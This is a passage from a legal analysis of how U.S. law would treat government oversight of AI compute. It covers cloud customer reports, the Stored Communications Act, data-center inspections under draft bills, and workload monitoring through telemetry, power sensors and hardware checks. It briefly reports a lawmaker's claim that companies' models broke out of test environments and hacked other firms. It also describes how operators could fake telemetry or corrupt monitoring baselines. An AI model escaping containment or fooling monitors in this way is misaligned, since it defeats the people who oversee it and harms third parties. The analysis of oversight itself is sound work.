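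Most of the customers in the January reports could not object. The proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, so a foreign customer was by definition outside the country, where Verdugo-Urquidez leaves foreigners with almost no Fourth Amendment protection. American companies with a foreign part-owner would have rights, but their names and payment details are the sort of information that Miller, the bank-records case, leaves unprotected even after Chatrie. They could argue more persuasively about facts that the cloud company did not already have and would have to ask them for, but the government could reply that Morton Salt would let it ask them the same questions directly.

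### Four ways to write the rule

The identity checks come close to the mildest design, in which the company keeps records and hands them over only under subpoena. California Bankers and Patel leave room for such a duty. The main danger is requiring too many records, because Chatrie would count against a duty to log everything every customer did, though not against a duty to record who rents the chips.

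Reports that depend on a fixed trigger are somewhat more open to challenge, because the government receives information without making a specific request. They should still survive if the trigger is a published number, the contents are facts the cloud company already has, and the company can contest any further question. The training reports would have needed changes on all of these points. The threshold also matters. A line at 10^26 operations would catch a few very large transactions, as the $10,000 line was meant to in 1970, but a line that most business customers crossed would no longer single out abnormal transactions.

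Requiring a monthly report on every customer would invite cloud companies to raise the Airbnb argument. The government could cite Whalen and the tax system in response, but it would have to explain why it needed details of millions of accounts to find a few dozen large training runs. I expect most courts would side with the companies, though the case would be closer if the report covered only accounts above some size.

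Standing access to a company's database would be the hardest to defend. The hotel owner in Patel at least knew when an officer was asking for the register. If officials can search a company's system at will, the company may never learn what they looked at, and it has no demand to challenge before a judge. The closest comparison is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records, which analysts could search once the phone companies had delivered them. In ACLU v. Clapper (2015), the Second Circuit held that the statute did not authorize the program, without deciding whether the program was constitutional. Congress then left the records with the phone companies and required a court order for specific searches.

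Under a milder arrangement in anti-money-laundering law, the Treasury sends banks the names of suspects, and the banks have two weeks to search their own records and report any matches. A cloud company could search its records for a list of front companies in the same way. If Commerce instead built its own database from triggered reports, Congress could restrict who may search it, as it did with the register of company owners, which state and local police need a court's authorization to use.

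### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

A customer-reporting rule can satisfy the Fourth Amendment and still conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving the government records about a customer, including ordinary account records and the contents of files, unless an exception applies.

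The Act sets out what officials need for each kind of information:

- **Basic subscriber details.** A subpoena is enough, including an administrative subpoena "authorized by a Federal or State statute". The list covers name, address, session times, length and type of service, telephone number or network address, and means of payment.
- **Other records about the customer.** Officials generally need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
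- **Stored contents.** Officials need a warrant in practice, as the Sixth Circuit's email decision of 2010 requires.

The identity details in the January proposal match the subscriber list almost item for item. The list does not include a customer's cybersecurity practices or an estimate of how many operations its training run will use. To get that information, Commerce would have to go to court as part of a criminal investigation, which a routine report does not involve.

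The Act also protects foreign customers. In Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the wider 1986 law protected an Indian citizen's Hotmail emails, which were stored on servers in the United States, because Congress had protected "any person". A foreign developer with no Fourth Amendment rights may therefore have a statutory objection to the training reports, so the Act is a more serious obstacle to the January proposal than the Constitution is.

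Some compute arrangements fall outside the Act, which applies to services offered "to the public". In Andersen Consulting v. UOP (1998), a federal judge in Chicago held that a company that gave a contractor access to its email system was not offering a service to the public. A data center built for a single AI company might fall outside the Act for the same reason. The Act also does not affect the September proposal, because a developer that reports its own training run, or an owner that reports its own cluster, is not disclosing a customer's records.

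### Can a regulation lift the ban?

An agency cannot repeal a statute by regulation, so Commerce would have to fit its reports into one of the exceptions. Its most likely argument starts with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which both orders behind the January proposal relied on. That Act lets the President, in a declared emergency, require people to report "complete information" about transactions with foreign interests. Commerce could argue that a report required under the Act is equivalent to a subpoena authorized by statute.

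I doubt this would succeed. The Stored Communications Act is the later and more specific law, and courts have read its list of permitted demands strictly. In FTC v. Netscape (2000), a federal judge in California held that a subpoena for pretrial evidence in a civil case was not a "trial subpoena" under the Act. A standing duty to file reports is even less like a trial subpoena. Commerce's own reading would also carry little weight, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes.

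Congress has also written the kind of exception that Commerce would need in a different statute. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts federal access to bank records, but it does not let banks withhold information that a federal statute "or rule promulgated thereunder" requires them to report. The Stored Communications Act, passed eight years later, has no such general exception.

Customer consent is a better route, because the Act allows disclosure with the customer's "lawful consent". Under the January proposal, cloud companies were already expected to notify customers that they might disclose identifying information, and a company could write consent into its terms of service. New York's 2018 law similarly required the platforms to get their hosts' agreement. It is less clear that consent is lawful when the government has ordered the company to refuse service to anyone who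 withholds it, and a foreign reseller's customers would have no agreement with the American provider.

Without one of these exceptions, Commerce could fine a cloud company for not reporting, and a customer could sue it for reporting, with damages of at least $1,000. The Act gives a defense to companies that relied in good faith on a "statutory authorization", but a company might not want to count on a regulation qualifying. Its safer course would be to ask a court to block the rule.

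Commerce has statutory subpoena power under export-control law, so in an export investigation it can demand the listed subscriber details from a particular cloud company without a new rule. Routine reports require an act of Congress that expressly overrides the Stored Communications Act.

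## Inspectors in data centers: the SAFE AI Act draft and existing inspection laws

Under a reporting rule, the government relies on what companies tell it. To check a report against the machines, it has to send someone to look at them. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies, but their bills mostly cover AI models rather than the buildings that house the chips. Older laws on defense production, exports, nuclear power and chemical weapons deal with physical inspection more directly.

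### Three bills about models

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency powers and due process. On December 2, according to Targeted News Service, they released a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

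As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

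Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions data centers. But the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is one of the main inputs. An evaluator at a developer's headquarters could not tell how many chips the developer was using in a rented data hall in Texas, so enforcing a limit on compute would probably require reports from the data center or a visit to it.

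Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues do not describe any power to inspect buildings in either bill.

The original FRONTIER Act shows how such verification might work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce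 Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and could ask for any records, staff or computer systems it reasonably needed. Smaller frontier developers would hire an auditor once a year and could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site without copying them.

The bill would give officials no right to enter buildings. Every large developer would have to register and list all its offices in the United States, but not its data centers. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending development of a dangerous model for up to 45 days, with a fine of up to $10 million for each day of disobedience, but the bill would not let officials enter the data center to check that the training run had stopped.

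Although the verifiers would be private organizations, their work would probably count as government action, as the railroads' drug tests did in Skinner. Commerce would license them, could order an extra assessment at any time, and could obtain their supporting materials on request. A developer that refused a verifier's request would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill provides no way to contest the request before the penalty starts. In Spirit Aerosystems, the Fifth Circuit objected to the same gap. Congress could fix it by letting the developer ask a judge to narrow a request before any penalty starts.

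### Inspection powers already in law

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the developer reports proposed in 2024, also lets the President inspect a person's books, records, and "premises or property" as needed to administer the Act. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inspection and make sure that no federal agency or other responsible source already has adequate data. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

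On paper, the section would let Commerce send someone to count chips. But its procedure for going to court covers subpoenas for testimony and documents and does not mention entry. A company that turned an inspector away could therefore be prosecuted even though no judge had approved the visit. San Francisco tried to prosecute the tenant in Camara for refusing an inspection without a warrant. A court would probably uphold the section by reading it to require an inspection warrant whenever the owner objected.

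The export-control statute, 50 U.S.C. 4820, is broader in one respect. Commerce may demand records from anyone subject to the statute, and if the person defies a subpoena, a federal court can order compliance after a hearing, which provides precompliance review. Commerce may also "inspect, search, detain, seize" items subject to export controls. Export regulations cover nearly every item in the United States, so a literal reading would allow agents to search any rack of advanced chips in Virginia.

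The Supreme Court has rejected that kind of reading before. In Almeida-Sanchez v. United States (1973), it held that the Border Patrol had unconstitutionally searched a car about 25 miles north of the Mexican border, even though a statute allowed warrantless searches within a reasonable distance of the border, because "no Act of Congress can authorize a violation of the Constitution". The export statute would still help a regulator who had a warrant, because it shows that Congress wanted Commerce to be able to examine controlled goods.

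Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officers visit foreign buyers before the agency grants an export license and after the goods arrive, but they cannot enter without cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the buyer to its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can move to add the buyer to the Entity List, which is much more restrictive. This gives buyers a strong reason to admit the officers.

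The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most intrusive system. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, traditionally at least two at each site. The plant's owner must give them a rent-free office and, once they have met the security and safety rules, "immediate unfettered access" like that of regular employees. Employees may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The Commission has limited how long an inspector may stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they supervise.

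Federal meat inspectors work in slaughterhouses every day that animals are killed, and bank examiners have long worked on site at the largest national banks. But unlike data centers, these businesses need federal permission to operate.

### Treaty inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants whose products could be diverted to make chemical weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 on the condition that inspectors get a warrant if an American owner refused them entry. Congress put that condition into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

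The Act requires the government to ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the treaty applies to the site, that the site was chosen under the treaty's procedures, and what the inspectors want to see. A judge who is satisfied must issue the warrant promptly. If they refuse a "challenge inspection", which another country demands when it accuses the United States of cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

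Congress also limited inspectors to records, equipment and processes related to the treaty. They may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty's annex on confidentiality requires it. Officials from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency may not accompany them, so a treaty visit cannot also serve as a search for unrelated violations. If an inspector's actions take an owner's property, the owner can sue the United States for compensation.

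For the widely used industrial chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 3, inspectors pick sites at random, weighted by geography and what they know about each plant. They must give at least 120 hours' notice, and a visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. BIS, which administers the chip controls, leads the American team that escorts the inspectors through industrial sites.

The chemical weapons law is the best available model for data centers because it covers private plants that mostly do harmless work and hold valuable secrets. It also weakens the case for warrantless entry. If Congress did not think it needed warrantless inspections to prevent the spread of chemical weapons, the government would struggle to show that it needs them to count chips. The government could fairly answer that the Senate's condition was a political compromise and that Congress allowed warrantless inspections of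 mines, but mines were already under detailed federal safety rules.

An international agreement on AI compute would face the same constraints, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### An illustrative inspection

A modest hypothetical program, which no agency has proposed, illustrates how the rules would apply. Congress would require operators of large data centers to register with Commerce and keep an inventory of their AI chips by serial number. Commerce would publish a list of the registered sites and choose 20 a year at random, using lottery numbers that anyone can check.

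One site drawn has 50,000 chips on its inventory. The visit goes as follows:

1. Inspectors ask the operator for consent. If the operator refuses, they show a judge the published list, the draw and the limits on what they will look at, and they get an inspection warrant.
2. They pick 200 serial numbers at random from the inventory, ask to see those chips, and read the numbers.
3. They also pick some machines on the floor and check that those are in the inventory.
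4. They do not look at customers' files, code or models, and they do not connect their own equipment to the network.
5. If some chips are missing, the operator has 30 days to explain before any fine.

Checking 200 randomly chosen chips is enough to detect a sizable loss. If 750 of the 50,000 chips, or 1.5 percent, were gone, each chip checked would have a 98.5 percent chance of being present. The chance that all 200 were present would be 0.985^200, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors would find at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. A loss of 750 H100s is also close to the threshold in the new export rule.

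Sampling from the inventory cannot reveal chips that the operator never listed, so the inspectors also start from the machines on the floor.

This visit would be a search, because the inspectors would enter a closed building. Reading the serial numbers may need separate authority. In Arizona v. Hicks (1987), police who were lawfully in an apartment after a shooting moved a stereo turntable they suspected was stolen to read its serial number. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a separate search, unlawful without probable cause. The case involved a home and a criminal investigation, but it suggests that the warrant should specify whether inspectors may open servers.

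Inspectors could often check a server's chips without opening it or seeing what the customer is running, because a technician can run a command that lists every chip's serial number. An operator could fake the output, so inspectors might open a few servers to compare, which would interrupt customers' work. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, stopping 50,000 chips would waste $100,000 an hour, so a sensible program would examine servers when they were idle or during scheduled maintenance.

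The random draw is the kind of neutral plan that Barlow's requires, and the 30 days allowed for an explanation help show that the program's aim is regulatory. If inspectors came to suspect smuggling and wanted evidence for a prosecution, they would need a criminal warrant to continue.

### Five ways to authorize the visit

Congress could authorize this count through surprise entry without a warrant, advance notice with a chance to object, an inspection warrant, a license condition, or permanent on-site evaluators.

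Inspectors could lawfully enter data centers by surprise without a warrant only if data centers were a closely regulated industry and the inspection program passed the Burger test. At present, probably neither condition would be met. Warrantless entry would also gain the government little, since inspectors with a warrant can arrive unannounced too.

Notice with a chance for review would suit a demand for the inventory, as it does for hotel registers after *Patel*. But under *See*, an inspector needs a warrant to enter a locked data hall over the owner's objection.

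Advance notice would do less harm to this inspection than to most others. A current rack of 72 chips weighs more than a ton, and an operator who had sold hundreds of chips could not easily buy replacements within five days. Chips borrowed from another site would not work either, because their serial numbers would not match the inventory. Notice would be a bigger problem if inspectors were checking what a cluster was used for, since an operator can change that in minutes.

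An inspection warrant has the firmest support in precedent. The government must complete some paperwork to get one, and the chemical-weapons law already provides a model for the affidavit. The main limitation is that a warrant authorizes a particular visit within a set period, so the government cannot easily use it to keep inspectors on site constantly.

**A license condition** could go further, but Congress would first have to create the license and decide who must hold it. MONITOR would license models, so a condition would bind the developer, who may not own the building or the chips and cannot waive the rights of the landlord or the cloud company. For a condition to cover the data hall, Congress would also need to license the operator, and the condition would have to be closely related to the reason for the license.

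Permanent evaluators are the most intrusive option. Counting chips would not justify them, since a few people could do that in a day. The SAFE draft would instead use them to test models.

Whether testing a model is a search depends on how the tester gets access. In Maryland v. Macon (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective did not conduct a search when he entered a bookstore open to the public and bought two magazines. An official who pays for a released model and tests it is in much the same position. An unreleased model on a company's own servers is more like the locked storeroom in the liquor cases, and an official who used it without consent would probably be conducting a search.

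The government's best defense for testing before a public release would be the passage in See that left room for inspections before a product goes on sale, since a company can decide whether to accept a test in order to sell a powerful model. Testing before internal use is harder to defend this way because the company isn't asking for permission to sell anything. The government would have to argue that internal use is itself dangerous enough to regulate. It has some recent evidence, since Jacobs justified the bill partly by saying that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other firms.

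The example of nuclear plants only partly supports placing inspectors in data centers. Nuclear plants are licensed, their resident inspectors enforce a detailed safety code, and a long record of accidents and near misses justifies the inspectors' presence. If the SAFE draft became law, the government could cite its federal standards for models as a comparable code. The draft has no licensing requirement, although the Secretary's power to block releases might come to work like one.

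Companies may well admit evaluators voluntarily, but they could later withdraw their consent. If a statute fined them for withdrawing it, the inspections would no longer be consensual.

### Tenants in shared buildings

Many data centers are shared through colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and each tenant keeps its own machines in a locked cage. The inspectors in the illustration might arrive at a hall with 30 tenants, only one of which has enough chips for the law to apply.

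A colocation landlord can admit inspectors to the corridors and power rooms but not to tenants' cages. In Stoner v. California (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room, and the Supreme Court held that the clerk could not waive the guest's rights, even though guests expect maids and repairmen to come in. A colocation landlord is in a similar position. Its contract may let technicians enter a cage for maintenance, such as restarting a tenant's servers, but that does not entitle them to admit the government.

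A warrant would have to identify the cage as well as the building. In Maryland v. Garrison (1987), police had a warrant for a third-floor apartment and did not know that the floor was divided into two apartments. The Court upheld the search because the mistake was reasonable, but said that officers had to stop once they realized they might be in the wrong apartment. Inspectors who discovered that a cage belonged to a company not listed in the warrant would likewise have to leave it alone.

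Congress could avoid most of these problems by choosing whom to inspect from a list of chip operators instead of a list of buildings. A neighbor's size would then not expose a small tenant to inspection. The law should also require inspectors to notify the tenant, as the chemical-weapons law requires written notice to both the owner and whoever runs the premises. The landlord may not know which of the tenant's machines are sensitive, and has less reason to object to their inspection.

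Cloud customers are in a different position because the cloud company owns the machines and can let an inspector read their serial numbers. A customer would have little to object to besides the interruption, unless the inspector copied the customer's files.

### Does permanent access take property?

A company could also argue that a right of access takes its property, so the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for it. It would rely mainly on Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021). California let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Two growers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the state had appropriated the growers' right to exclude people from their land, which was a taking even though the organizers had access only part of the time.

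Evaluators with a desk and a pass for every working day would have far more access than the organizers did. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that "government health and safety inspection regimes will generally not constitute takings," and he gave two reasons. Owners have traditionally had no right to exclude an official who is carrying out a reasonable search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property right from them. The government may also make access a condition of a benefit such as a license if the condition is related to the benefit and roughly proportionate to its effects. Among the inspection laws Roberts cited was the one that authorizes inspections of nuclear materials.

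The takings argument therefore adds almost nothing for ordinary inspections. If the 200-chip count is a reasonable search, it is not a taking, and if it is unreasonable, the company has a better claim under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent raised a problem that matters more for AI. He doubted that the majority's exceptions would cover all the ordinary laws that let officials onto private property, and he asked which benefits would count. In Horne, the Court refused to call selling raisins a special government benefit, and running a data center may be more like that than like operating a reactor.

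Permanent evaluators are more vulnerable to a takings claim, because some of their work might not look like an inspection. If they ran their own tests on the company's chips, the company could argue that the government had taken computing time as it had once taken the growers' raisins. The government would reply that regulated companies routinely pay to prove that their products are safe, as drug makers do when they fund clinical trials. That reply is stronger if the company runs the tests and the evaluators watch.

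An owner who won a takings claim would usually get money, not an order to remove the evaluators. In Knick v. Township of Scott (2019), the Court said that judges generally should not block a taking as long as the owner can sue for compensation. That compensation could be small. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), the Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable equipment on her roof, but the state's usual payment for such equipment was one dollar. Compensation for giving evaluators an office and a badge would be higher, but not enough to deter the government.

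### Trade secrets

The information evaluators learned could be worth far more than the space they occupied. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government can take them by disclosing them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. Using or disclosing data submitted in those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. For data submitted after 1978, Monsanto had no claim over the uses and disclosures that the statute by then expressly allowed.

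A strong promise of confidentiality in a compute law would thus give companies a claim to compensation if the government broke it. If the law instead warned that officials might publish test results, a developer that then submitted a model would have a weaker claim. But such a warning does not always defeat the claim. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The judges did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was enough in exchange for the secrets.

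The serial numbers in the illustration would reveal little, although a complete inventory would show rivals how much capacity a company had. Evaluators who tested unreleased models might learn training methods, safety weaknesses and launch plans. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can already lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, but criminal law does not stop an evaluator who remembers those secrets from joining a competitor. Congress could bar evaluators from working for a rival for some years.

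Money is also a poor remedy for a leak, since nobody can make a competitor forget a training method or return stolen model weights. Limits on access before anyone sees the secret would be a company's most useful protection. The July version of FRONTIER would let developers impose security rules on auditors and verifiers, and the chemical-weapons law keeps research data off limits in most cases. A law that gave evaluators access to models would need similar rules, including one that kept the weights on the company's own machines.

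## Monitoring what customers run: workload reports, encryption and hardware checks

Inspectors who count the chips in a data center don't learn what the chips are computing. Officials need that information to enforce a law that limits large training runs, and a cloud company can supply it in varying detail, from a monthly bill to the customer's own code. The constitutional objections get stronger as officials seek more detail.

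### Bills, signals and code

Billing records already let a cloud company establish that most customers cannot have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations that Commerce proposed in September 2024. An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in its fastest arithmetic, so a customer that rented 10,000 of them for 30 days cannot have performed more than about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. A customer that rented 50,000 for the same month could have crossed it. Heim and colleagues call the most a customer could have computed the theoretical compute budget. This limit does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or answered users' questions. A customer could split a run among several cloud companies, so Heim and colleagues would also measure how fast each customer can compute.

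Telling these uses apart requires reading signals from the running chips. A training run repeats a short cycle in which the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. Running a finished model, called inference, has no such regular cycle. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of chip, without access to any code or data. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. If the same rate held in practice, a regulator who checked 10,000 customers that were not training models would wrongly suspect about 300. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises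 that it had not been trained on.

Whoever controls a machine's software could fake these readings, so some researchers have measured electricity use with external sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. A regulator using this method would need access to the machines and probably a permanent presence on site.

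Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had the operator declare its work in advance and then looked for anything that did not match. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the moments when hidden training was running, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 50,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. The method also fails if the operator corrupts the recordings of declared work that serve as the baseline.

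A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. In the computer simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this approach detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings, or about three a day. Other equipment with a similar power cycle would also set off the alarm.

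Even collecting readings from a meter outside the machines may be a search. In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing inside. The search was reasonable without a warrant because the city wanted to run its grid, not prosecute anyone, but the judges warned that shorter intervals could change the result. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues modeled needs at least two readings a second. A data center has less claim to privacy than a home, but such a meter's only purpose would be to find out what was happening inside.

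Inspecting code, data and models is the deepest level of monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look alike from outside, so officials might need to inspect at this level more often in future.

### What confidential computing hides

A cloud company can ordinarily access a customer's data while a chip is processing it, even if the customer has encrypted the stored copy. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware that keeps the data and the model encrypted throughout, with keys that the cloud company never holds. The hardware also issues a signed record of the software that was loaded, so the customer can check the setup remotely.

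Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows AI workloads. They work for a vendor of the technology, so they have an interest in low figures. Inference slowed by about 1 to 3 percent and training on eight chips by 10 to 13 percent. Some developers will probably leave the protection off for long training runs, so their cloud companies will still be technically able to inspect those runs.

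The protected mode also disables the tools that show in detail which programs a chip is running. It does not change how much energy the chip uses, so monitoring based on electricity use would probably still work. A regulator with no access to the content could therefore still have a fair idea of whether a customer was training a model.

Outsiders cannot fully check the protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that most of the system's elements were closed to researchers. A government that accepted the chip's signed records as evidence would therefore have to trust Nvidia that much of their content was accurate.

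### Lu's line between usage and content

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, draws the constitutional line between objective usage figures and content. On this view, the government could require cloud companies to report how much compute a customer bought, when a training run took place and who paid. These facts resemble the numbers a telephone subscriber dials, and the companies already record them for their own business. Forcing a company to decrypt a customer's data would probably be an unconstitutional search.

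The argument about content relies heavily on encryption. Courts protect a locked briefcase because its owner took steps to keep others out, and Lu thinks a customer who encrypts its files has done the same. The law professor Orin Kerr objected in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the police from translating it. Lu sides with critics who reply that a modern encryption key, unlike a foreign language, can't be worked out by study.

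The Supreme Court decided Chatrie after the article appeared, and the ruling makes that dispute less important because the majority did not make encryption a condition for protecting files on a company's servers. A developer could now argue that the Fourth Amendment protects its code and models on rented machines even if it did not encrypt them. Encryption would still help by showing that the cloud company's staff never saw the files in the ordinary course of business. The government could respond that Chatrie concerned a person, not a company.

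Terms of service could undo the protection, though Lu found courts divided on this. A federal judge in California held that a man who accepted Microsoft's terms had consented to its scan of his online folders, whereas the Sixth Circuit held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not end its customers' privacy. Courts that sided with users looked closely at the wording of the terms and compared online accounts to physical spaces, where people often keep their rights even after letting others in. Lu adds that many users don't read the terms, but this point helps a large AI developer less, because its lawyers may have negotiated the contract. A clause allowing the government to inspect the developer's files would probably count as consent to a search, but a general promise to obey the law probably would not.

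The signals that reveal training fit neither of Lu's categories neatly. A chip's power draw contains none of the customer's code, yet officials would collect it to find out what the code was doing. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that the device showed only heat on the outer walls and that anything about the inside was inferred. The Supreme Court held that the scan was still a search. A cloud customer could argue that collecting power readings is a search for the same reason, so calling them "metrics" does not settle the matter. The government's position would be strongest for readings that the cloud company already keeps to maintain its machines, and weakest for new readings that the law ordered it to collect.

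### A duty to report and a duty to look

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but Skinner, the railroad drug-testing case, shows that it applies when the government is behind the search. The Supreme Court has not given lower courts one clear test for when a private search counts as the government's. According to Lu, the Ninth Circuit considers whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the searcher meant to help the government. In the Sixth Circuit, a private party acts for the government if it performs a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely enough.

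Courts have worked out most of this law in cases about images of child sexual abuse. As *Hashing It Out* explains, Google computes a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, for every file users upload. It compares the result with the hashes of images its employees have already identified as abuse. No law requires Google to scan, but if it finds a match, federal law requires it to report the match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

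In *United States v. William Miller* (2020), a Sixth Circuit case unrelated to the bank-records case of the same name, the defendant argued that Google had become an agent of the police by reporting his files. The court disagreed because Congress had required Google to report what it knew but not to search for anything.

A compute rule could copy that arrangement. The January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report large foreign training runs they knew about, and Lu concludes that this would not have made the companies government agents. That seems right for runs a company could recognize from the contract. The conclusion is less clearly right for the follow-up questions Commerce could have sent, because a company might have had to examine a customer's work to answer them.

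If a rule ordered every cloud company to run a training classifier on its customers, the companies could hardly claim to be monitoring for their own reasons. In United States v. Bebris (2021), Facebook avoided being treated as a government agent by declaring that it had its own business reasons to keep abuse images off its platform. Cloud companies ban some harmful uses in their terms, but Lu found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train.

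A company's search can be lawful even if the company acts as the government's agent. The railroads in Skinner were agents, and the Court upheld their drug tests. A customer also has to show that the company searched something the Fourth Amendment protects. If a court treated chip-use signals as ordinary business records, a company could read them on federal orders without violating the Fourth Amendment. If the orders extended to code or training data, the government would have to justify the search as if its own officers had carried it out.

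### Opening what the software flags

After a private search, officials can repeat what the private party did without a warrant, but they cannot go further. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at the National Center opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that the center was a government body or at least a government agent, although it is a private nonprofit, and that its analyst had searched more than AOL had. A private clearinghouse that Congress set up to receive reports about training runs could fall under the same rule.

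In *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), a government agent opened email attachments without a warrant. Google's system had flagged them, but no employee had looked at them, and the Ninth Circuit held that the agent had gone beyond Google's search. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Maher* (2024), adding that the match might well have justified a warrant and that Google's terms of service did not authorize the police to open the file. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that a match is reliable enough that officers learn nothing new by opening the file.

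A training classifier would satisfy neither group of courts. A hash match means that a file is almost certainly identical to one that a person has already seen, whereas an alert from a classifier that is right 98 percent of the time shows only that some computation resembles training, and nothing about the model's purpose. Officials who opened a customer's files because of such an alert would learn much that the cloud company did not know. They could instead use the alert as a reason to question the customer, issue a subpoena that the customer could contest, or ask a judge for a warrant.

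Lu points out that officials can rely on more of what a cloud company finds if its own employees confirm each alert. But the more the company investigates because officials want it to, the more it looks like a government agent.

### Hardware that answers one question

Some engineers hope to avoid these disputes with hardware that reports a single fact, such as whether a training run has passed a legal limit. This hardware would provide the kind of limited proof that Heim and colleagues hoped confidential computing would allow. The government could argue that a check this narrow is not a search.

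Its authority would come from drug cases. In United States v. Place (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that having a trained dog sniff luggage was not a search, because the sniff revealed only whether drugs were present and left the owner's other belongings hidden. The police still lost because they had held the bags for 90 minutes. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it. The Court held that a chemical test that can show only whether a powder is cocaine does not invade any legitimate privacy interest. Illinois v. Caballes (2005) extended the reasoning to a dog sniffing a car during an ordinary traffic stop.

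All three decisions depend on the fact that nobody has a right to possess illegal drugs. Training a very large model, however, is lawful. Under the September 2024 proposal, a developer that passed 10^26 operations would have broken the law only if it failed to report, so a "yes" from the chip would reveal a lawful business fact that rivals would like to know. The government's argument would be much stronger if Congress banned unlicensed training above some limit and the chip could check for a license, because a "yes" would then reveal only a violation.

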